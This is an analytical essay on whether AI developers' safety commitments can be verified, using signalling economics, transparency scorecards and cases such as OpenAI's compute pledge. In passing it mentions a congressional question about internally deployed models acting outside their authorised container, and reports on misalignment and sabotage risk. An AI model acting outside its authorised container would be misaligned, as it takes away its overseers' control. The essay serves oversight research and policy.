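# Can the safety commitments of closed AI developers be trusted?

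## What do AI developers promise, and what do they keep closed?

AI developers make safety commitments, which are public statements of what they do, or will do, to limit the risks of their models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. These companies keep much of the evidence about their models and working practices private, so outsiders checking whether a commitment is kept usually have to start from what the developer says.

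Closed AI developers guard their models' weights most closely. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model, study it and alter it. A closed model, such as Claude, is one whose weights stay with the developer, so everyone else uses it through a product or a programming interface. An open-weight model, such as those released by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, is one whose weights anyone may download. The download doesn't include the training data or any account of how the company tested the model and decided to release it. A company can be open about its weights or its practices without being open about both.

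AI developers mostly set out their commitments in a few standard kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, which has sections on risk reports, external review and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards for it. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A risk report is a periodic argument about the risks of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. In the misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue its case about the risk of models pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

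Trusting a commitment means relying on the developer's word, while verifying it takes evidence that would still count if the developer were lying or, as is probably more common, honestly mistaken. Someone who has seen that evidence can verify a commitment that others still have to take on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked that section of the August report against a private version and other non-public data. METR could verify some of what Anthropic had written, but people who read the review are relying on METR's word.

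### Four kinds of commitment

Some commitments are claims about what a model can or can't do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", where the threshold is roughly the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. One successful demonstration would refute such a claim, but supporting it is much harder, because a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools.

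*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how to test whether a model could coach a novice to build a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks, but nobody can run it. Testers can approximate it in a real laboratory with a harmless substitute for the weapon, which is slow and expensive, or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, as most did in 2024. A model that does badly on the quiz is probably no substitute for an expert, but one that does well might have memorised the answers or might still be useless for laboratory work. So the evidence that a model can't help consists of the tests, the results and a record of how hard the testers tried. That evidence is considerably stronger if someone else makes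 the attempt on the same model with the same freedom to train it further. Anthropic conceded in the February announcement that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR later agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Claims about safeguards describe the measures meant to keep people from misusing a capable model. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of defence, "each designed to catch potential misuse that might pass through previous barriers": controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers (models that screen prompts and answers as they pass), slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to break its rules). Such a claim can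 fail in two ways. The layers may not be running on every route by which customers reach the model, which can be checked only from configurations and logs. Or they may be running and still not stop a determined attacker, and the useful evidence on that is a record of who tried, how hard they tried, and how many got through.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a recent example of that second sort of evidence. Anthropic had promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants" (a bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find). In October 2026 it said it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Unlike most claims about safeguards, this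 one was specific enough that it could have turned out false, but Anthropic itself set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result.

Commitments about process concern who tests a model, who reviews the tests and who decides. Anthropic says in its summary of version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, that the policy "gives the LTBT the power to approve our selection of external reviewers". The LTBT, or Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a company body separate from its management. Verifying a claim like this requires evidence such as contracts, minutes, dated sign-offs and the reviewers' testimony, which outsiders rarely see. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders probably couldn't have discovered this if the company hadn't volunteered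 it.

Outsiders may be unable to check a process commitment even when it is precise. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone with access to a usage log could find a breach in minutes, but Anthropic keeps that log private.

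The remaining promises are conditional and concern future conduct. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or even development until it does. In his worked example, the capability is advising a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't deploy the model, or even keep it. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky also suggests requiring the safeguards when a model gets close to having the capability.

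Developers' safety promises vary in how specific they are. OpenAI's framework, as it stood when Karnofsky wrote, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind's listed worrying capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply, which makes a breach hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" protective measures were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, loosened this commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

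Nobody can observe whether a developer would keep a conditional promise until the condition is met. Outsiders then need to know that the model crossed the threshold and what the company did next, and the developer normally controls the evidence for both. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he believed it possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition is harder to check than a capability threshold because it depends on a belief inside the company. Evaluators can test a model for a capability, but there is no comparable test for what executives believe. Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to be extended if safety progress disappoints by January.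 Outsiders could in principle check the dates, but Anthropic decides whether progress was satisfactory.

The developer also writes the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle, and complains that the switch broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defends early commitments, which are often vague and under-justified, as something like a first product release that companies should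 try out and improve. That seems a fair defence of revising a plan, but it is less helpful to people who made decisions based on the old text.

### What stays inside, and why

Besides the weights, a closed developer usually withholds its training data and methods. It may also have models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, known outside the company only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Full transcripts and logs of what models did in tests and internal use mostly stay private too. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, a US congressman asked for the logs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released them or addressed a question about how many times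 in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

AI developers disclose their security arrangements only in outline. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned controls includes multi-party approval for access to model weights and decoy files of fake weights, but the company says it kept the description general to avoid helping attackers. Developers disclose even less about the reasons for their internal decisions. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only guess why Anthropic had held back Model 2, suggesting that it might be a specialised internal tool, that it might be too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might have helped rivals.

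Developers give three main reasons for keeping these things closed. The most straightforward is the risk of theft. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Karnofsky points out, so a thief can get around even flawless safeguards on the public product. The second reason is misuse. In the public version of its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. The third reason is that disclosure would help competitors, and the same passage gives commercial sensitivity as the other ground for redaction.

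Anthropic gives safety as well as commercial reasons for keeping information from competitors. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the details would hurt the company commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

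Some of these reasons justify more secrecy than others. The risk of theft justifies withholding model weights and security details, and the risk of misuse justifies removing dangerous instructions from a transcript. Neither obviously justifies withholding a count of incidents. Concern about competitors can be used to justify withholding nearly anything, and because commercial interest and public safety both favor secrecy, an outsider can't tell which one led a developer to withhold something.

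### How much developers disclose

The best measure of disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, safeguards and outside evaluations; and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

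| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Some of the drop in scores after 2024 comes from changes in measurement. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But companies also cooperated less. The share of those approached that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, including OpenAI (down 14), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). Stricter scoring does not explain at least one company's retreat. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

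Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The scores are also becoming dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models they are based on.

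The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Writer, which sells to businesses and keeps its weights closed, finished in the top three.

A company can also score high on the Index without anyone having checked its promises, because the Index measures disclosure. For example, a company earns the point for protection against model theft by describing its security measures, whether or not they would prevent theft. Three indicators come closer to verification because they require the code and prompts an outsider would need to rerun the developer's tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to rerun them.

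## When is a promise credible if nobody can inspect it?

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly using job applicants and salesmen as examples. In their models, a sender knows something that a receiver would like to know. Here the sender is a developer that knows whether it is keeping its safety commitments, and the receivers are the customers, governments and members of the public deciding how far to trust it. Suppose every developer is either a keeper, which does what it promised, or a breaker, which doesn't. A promise is credible to the extent that it should change a sensible receiver's estimate of which type the developer is.

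### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a job applicant, Sally, whose ability her employer can't observe. In one version, Sally wants the demanding job only if she is able enough to enjoy it, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can just ask her. In another, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

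A developer's safety promise looks much like the second version. Developers who would keep the promise and those who would break it both want customers' trust and light regulation, and publishing a safety framework costs them about the same. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general result: if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, no message is informative in equilibrium (a state in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone). The promise is empty because it is free and every type of developer wants the same response. Being free would not be enough to make it empty, since Sally's claim was also free in the version where the employer could believe it.

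Cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports truthfully but vaguely, revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants a regulator to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. The regulator can't rely on an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. But the developer can credibly report whether the figure is above or below 0.3. The regulator then estimates safety at 0.15 if the report is "below" and 0.65 if it is "above". A developer whose true figure is 0.2 wants the regulator to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. The cutoff is 0.3 because a developer with exactly that figure is indifferent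 between the two reports. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even this crude report would not be credible.

Developers presumably want to avoid a catastrophe, as the public does, so their word is probably worth something, though more when they warn of a danger that is bad for business than when they offer reassurance. Farrell and Rabin also admit that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theory allows. It isn't clear how much of that honesty would survive in a company with billions of dollars at stake.

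### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes how an able worker can prove their ability to an employer who can't observe it. In its main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would raise either worker's pay by 1, but it would cost the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75. Only the more productive worker gains by getting it, so employers can tell the two apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

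The same reasoning applies to a developer that delays a release to do more testing. Suppose public trust is worth 100 to any developer, and a three-month delay costs a breaker 120 but a keeper only 60, because the keeper had planned to spend much of that time testing anyway. Only keepers will delay, so a delay is good evidence that a developer is a keeper. If the delay costs both 60, both will bear that cost and outsiders will learn nothing. To distinguish them, the signal must cost breakers more than the trust is worth and keepers less. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that this kind of honesty is wasteful, since the better types spend more than they would if receivers could see who they were.

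Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied costly signals to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their definition covers statements and actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
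| Tying hands | On going back on a public commitment | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Investment in more interpretable models |

Anthropic held back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, a decision the report's three researchers class as an installment cost. The cost is real, but outsiders can read it as a sign of caution only if they know that the product was ready and why the company waited. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the general problem "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A company would find it hard to fake a testing facility, but fairly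 easy to build one and then ignore its results.

Tying hands is the kind closest to a published safety commitment. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their freedom to change their minds. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because others would have little reason to trust its promises.

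By that standard, most safety frameworks bind developers only loosely, since a developer can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did when it loosened its promise to stop developing dangerous models. To bind itself more tightly, a developer could sign contracts that customers can enforce, deposit money that it forfeits after a breach, or give an outside body a veto over releases. Each of these may tie the developer to a rule that later turns out to be bad, and they all depend on somebody being able to establish a breach.

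### When silence should count against a developer

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, contrasts cheap talk, in which the sender is free to lie, with models in which the sender can withhold information but can't falsify it. A developer holding a signed report from an outside evaluator is roughly in the second position. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that a salesman in this position discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

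Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which each disclosure gives another silent developer a reason to disclose. For example, five developers might have outside reports that give them safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing, so they do. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The average then falls to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

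Milgrom is explicit that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders usually can't verify that about an AI developer, so a result missing from a system card may mean that the test went badly or that nobody ran it. If Milgrom's argument worked in practice, outsiders could treat every such gap as an admission and would hardly need to compel disclosure.

Developers can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, which weakens the inference further. Suppose each of the five developers loses 25 by publishing a report, because it helps thieves or competitors. The developers with 100 and 80 still publish. The developer with 60 would be left with 35 if it published, but would get the average of the remaining three, 40, if it stayed silent, so it stays silent. Silence now covers a middling developer as well as two poor ones, so outsiders can't treat it as proof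 of the worst. However, a developer with a bad report can claim the same loss.

Some good news is also hard to prove. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as a given standard but not that she plays no better, because listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Developers have the same problem whenever they want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Even an honest developer may have no document that proves this, so unravelling can't start.

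A developer that publishes a lot can still choose what to publish. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. Readers of a long system card might do the same if they knew which tests the developer could have included.

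### A worked example with an audit

The effect of hiding bad reports depends heavily on whether outsiders know that an audit took place. Suppose 400 developers all make the same promise and 200 keep it. Because every developer makes the promise, it leaves the chance that any one of them will keep it at 50 per cent.

Suppose that every developer commissions an audit, an outside check of its claims against non-public evidence. The audit catches 60 per cent of breakers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of keepers, so 190 of the 200 keepers and 80 of the 200 breakers get a clean report. A clean report raises the chance that a developer is a keeper to 190 ÷ (190 + 80), or about 70 per cent, but about three in ten developers with clean reports are still breaking their promise.

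If developers can suppress bad reports but announced their audits beforehand, everyone knows that a silent developer has a bad report. The chance that it keeps its promises is then 10 ÷ (10 + 120), or about 8 per cent, so it gains nothing by suppressing the report.

The result changes if only half the developers of each type commission an audit and outsiders don't know which half. Among the keepers, 100 are silent because they had no audit and 5 because they are hiding a false alarm. Among the breakers, 100 are silent because they had no audit and 60 because they are hiding a correct finding. The chance that a silent developer is a keeper is now 105 ÷ (105 + 160), or about 40 per cent.

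| What outsiders see | Keepers | Breakers | Chance of a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise alone | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Clean report, all commission audits | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Silence, all commission audits | 10 | 120 | 8% |
| Clean report, half commission audits secretly | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| Silence, half commission audits secretly | 105 | 160 | 40% |

The auditors are equally good in both cases, and a published clean report raises trust by the same amount. But a developer with a bad report loses 42 percentage points of trust in the first case and only 10 in the second. If just a tenth of developers commissioned secret audits, silence would lower the estimate to about 49 per cent, so a developer would lose very little trust by staying silent.

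These figures assume that keepers and breakers are equally likely to commission an audit. Breakers would probably be more reluctant, which would make the lack of a published audit somewhat stronger evidence that a developer is a breaker. A second clean report would raise the chance that the developer is a keeper to about 85 per cent, but only if the second auditor's mistakes are independent of the first's. Two auditors using the same tests on the same documents might well miss the same breakers. The easiest improvement is for a developer to announce the audit and commit to publishing the result before anyone knows what it will be, so an evaluator's publication terms matter about as much as its skill.

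### When breaking a promise pays

Outsiders want to influence what developers do as well as to form accurate beliefs about them. The standard condition comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker set out in 1968. Breaking a promise pays when

gain from breaking > chance of detection × loss if detected.

If a developer gains 100 by breaking a promise and loses 150 if exposed, the chance of detection must exceed 100 ÷ 150, or two thirds, to make breaking it a net loss. The audit in the example catches 60 per cent of breakers. Even if every bad report became public, a breaker would expect to lose 0.6 × 150 = 90 and would still gain 10 overall. So an audit can make outsiders' beliefs more accurate without being strong enough to change a developer's behaviour.

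False alarms slightly raise the detection rate needed, because keeping a promise doesn't fully protect a developer. With a 5 per cent risk of being wrongly accused, a developer that keeps its promise still expects to lose 7.5, so the chance of detecting a broken promise has to exceed about 72 per cent.

A promise is no longer cheap talk when breaking it is likely enough to be detected and the resulting losses are large enough. Sobel mentions the framed degree on a doctor's wall, which patients can reasonably assume is genuine because doctors face large penalties for misrepresenting their credentials. Anyone could print a degree, but displaying one is much riskier for a fraud than for a real doctor. A safety promise backed by a serious risk of exposure is likewise riskier for developers who break it than for those who keep it, as Spence's signals require.

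The gain from a breach is unlikely to stay fixed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2025) warned in comments on a Californian draft report that companies may have stronger incentives to abandon transparency commitments as their models improve. A more capable model may bring in more revenue, so delaying it to comply would cost more. If the gain in the example rose from 100 to 140, the chance of detection would have to exceed 93 per cent to deter a breach. If it rose above 150, even certain detection wouldn't be enough without a larger loss, perhaps from fines or damages. The formula also counts only the developer's own losses, so it includes harm to other people only to the extent that someone makes the developer pay for it.

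### Is reputation enough?

A developer might reply that it already has plenty to lose, because customers, employees and governments would trust it less after a broken promise, and it will need them for years. This argument is reasonable, and it explains why companies often keep promises they have no legal duty to keep.

Reputation works best when the relationship is long. Suppose trust earns a developer an extra 20 a year, and the developer values each year's earnings at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Future trust is then worth 20 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 180. The risk of losing it outweighs a one-off gain of 100 from breaking the promise as long as the chance of discovery is above 56 per cent. But if the managers think the race to build powerful AI may soon be over, and value each year's earnings at only 80 per cent of the previous year's, future trust is worth 80, and they would break the promise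 even if they were sure to be caught. Some people at AI companies do expect the next few years to be decisive, which makes reputation a less reliable safeguard.

The people who can punish the developer for breaking a promise must also care whether it is kept. A business that buys a coding assistant will notice if the assistant writes bad code. Weak safeguards against biological weapons give the business much less reason to switch, since the harm would fall mainly on strangers and a competitor's safeguards may be no better. Employees and governments probably care more, though governments may also want the developer to move fast.

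The biggest difficulty is that people can't punish a breach they don't know about. Customers can see whether a developer published a system card, so reputation may well be enough to enforce that promise, but they can't see whether it ran the tests properly or followed its own rules on internal use. Reputation can add to the developer's loss if such a breach is discovered, but it does little to help anyone discover it. It can even discourage candour. When Anthropic volunteered that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, it exposed itself to criticism that a quieter company would have avoided.

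Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors addressed this problem for AI development in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They argued that statements of principle weren't enough and that developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning claims that are specific enough to be false and that outsiders can test against evidence. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims. Some are institutional, such as third-party audits, bounties for finding flaws and the sharing of incident reports. Others are technical, such as audit trails for AI systems, secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power. Most would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise, but the paper left open who would make developers adopt them.

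In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage later extended the argument to competitors and rival states. If they can't tell whether others are being careful, he expects more of them to cut corners on safety for fear of being exploited or outcompeted. Credible signals that others are being careful would make it easier for them to be careful too.

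## Have developers kept their commitments so far?

Developers have a mixed record of keeping their commitments. Promises to publish something are the easiest to judge, because anyone can look for the document. Two scorecards cover many companies, but both depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Individual cases are better evidence of how developers behave when a promise becomes inconvenient.

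### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on models, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each.

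Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other companies.

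Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically; the eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in their abstract and 23 per cent in their results, apparently because they count Palantir as a zero in the first and a perfect score in the second.

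A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which falls far short of showing that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well without disclosing how, to avoid helping thieves. Meta's zero is odder because anyone could download the weights of its main model at the time, although the promise also covered models it hadn't released.

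A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points on weight security by stating that they had secure research environments, which no outsider had to inspect. Some promises were also so vague that it is hard to imagine a company failing to keep them. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

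### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but more of what they do. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades.

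| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Only the top four and xAI had published a safety framework. The reviewers mainly complained that these five frameworks leave a lot of room for discretion. Few thresholds are quantitative, so it is often unclear what evidence would oblige a company to add safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it isn't clear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. It is hard to catch a company breaking a framework that requires so little.

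One objection to the index is that it grades disclosure and the graders' own priorities as much as conduct. The Future of Life Institute concedes much of this. It couldn't verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true, and it admits that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company that kept all its promises could still lose marks on two of the indicators. One records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

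The index is therefore more useful as a guide to what the frameworks contain than as a test of whether companies follow them. It puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google near the top, as the White House scores do, but that agreement is weak evidence because both scorecards draw mostly on the same companies' self-reports.

### Missed deadlines

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check whether the companies kept this promise without their help, because it had a deadline and required a public document.

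Several companies kept the commitment they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also signed in Seoul, but neither had published a framework by the Future of Life Institute's cut-off in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline.

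xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a slightly more complicated case. It arrived in Paris with a document labelled a draft and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that this deadline had passed without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the finished framework in August. One could argue that the draft satisfied the letter of the Seoul commitment, but xAI clearly missed the deadline that it had set for itself.

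Whether Google kept its commitments depends on what counts as a release. Under the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had conducted. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report, and within days opened it to people with free accounts. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card (similar to a system card) about three weeks after the launch. Critics said the card gave too little detail, and in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments.

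Google can argue that it didn't break the wording of the commitments, which gave no deadline for the report. That isn't a very good defence, because the point of publishing safety tests is to let people judge a model before they use it, and calling a model experimental doesn't make it less risky. Outsiders could confirm the length of the delay to the day, but they had to take Google's word that it had run the tests before the launch.

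### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and it is probably the most valuable thing an AI company can offer a research team.

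OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly as he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

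In a later investigation by The New Yorker, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it was saving better hardware for work that made money.

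In 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. The company replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In a post carried by NDTV, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

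OpenAI's original promise was narrower. Its 2023 announcement dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent AI, and described the new work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, so the company has some basis for denying that the whole amount belonged to Superalignment. But if the 20 per cent can also be used for the existing work on product safety, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge by carrying on as before.

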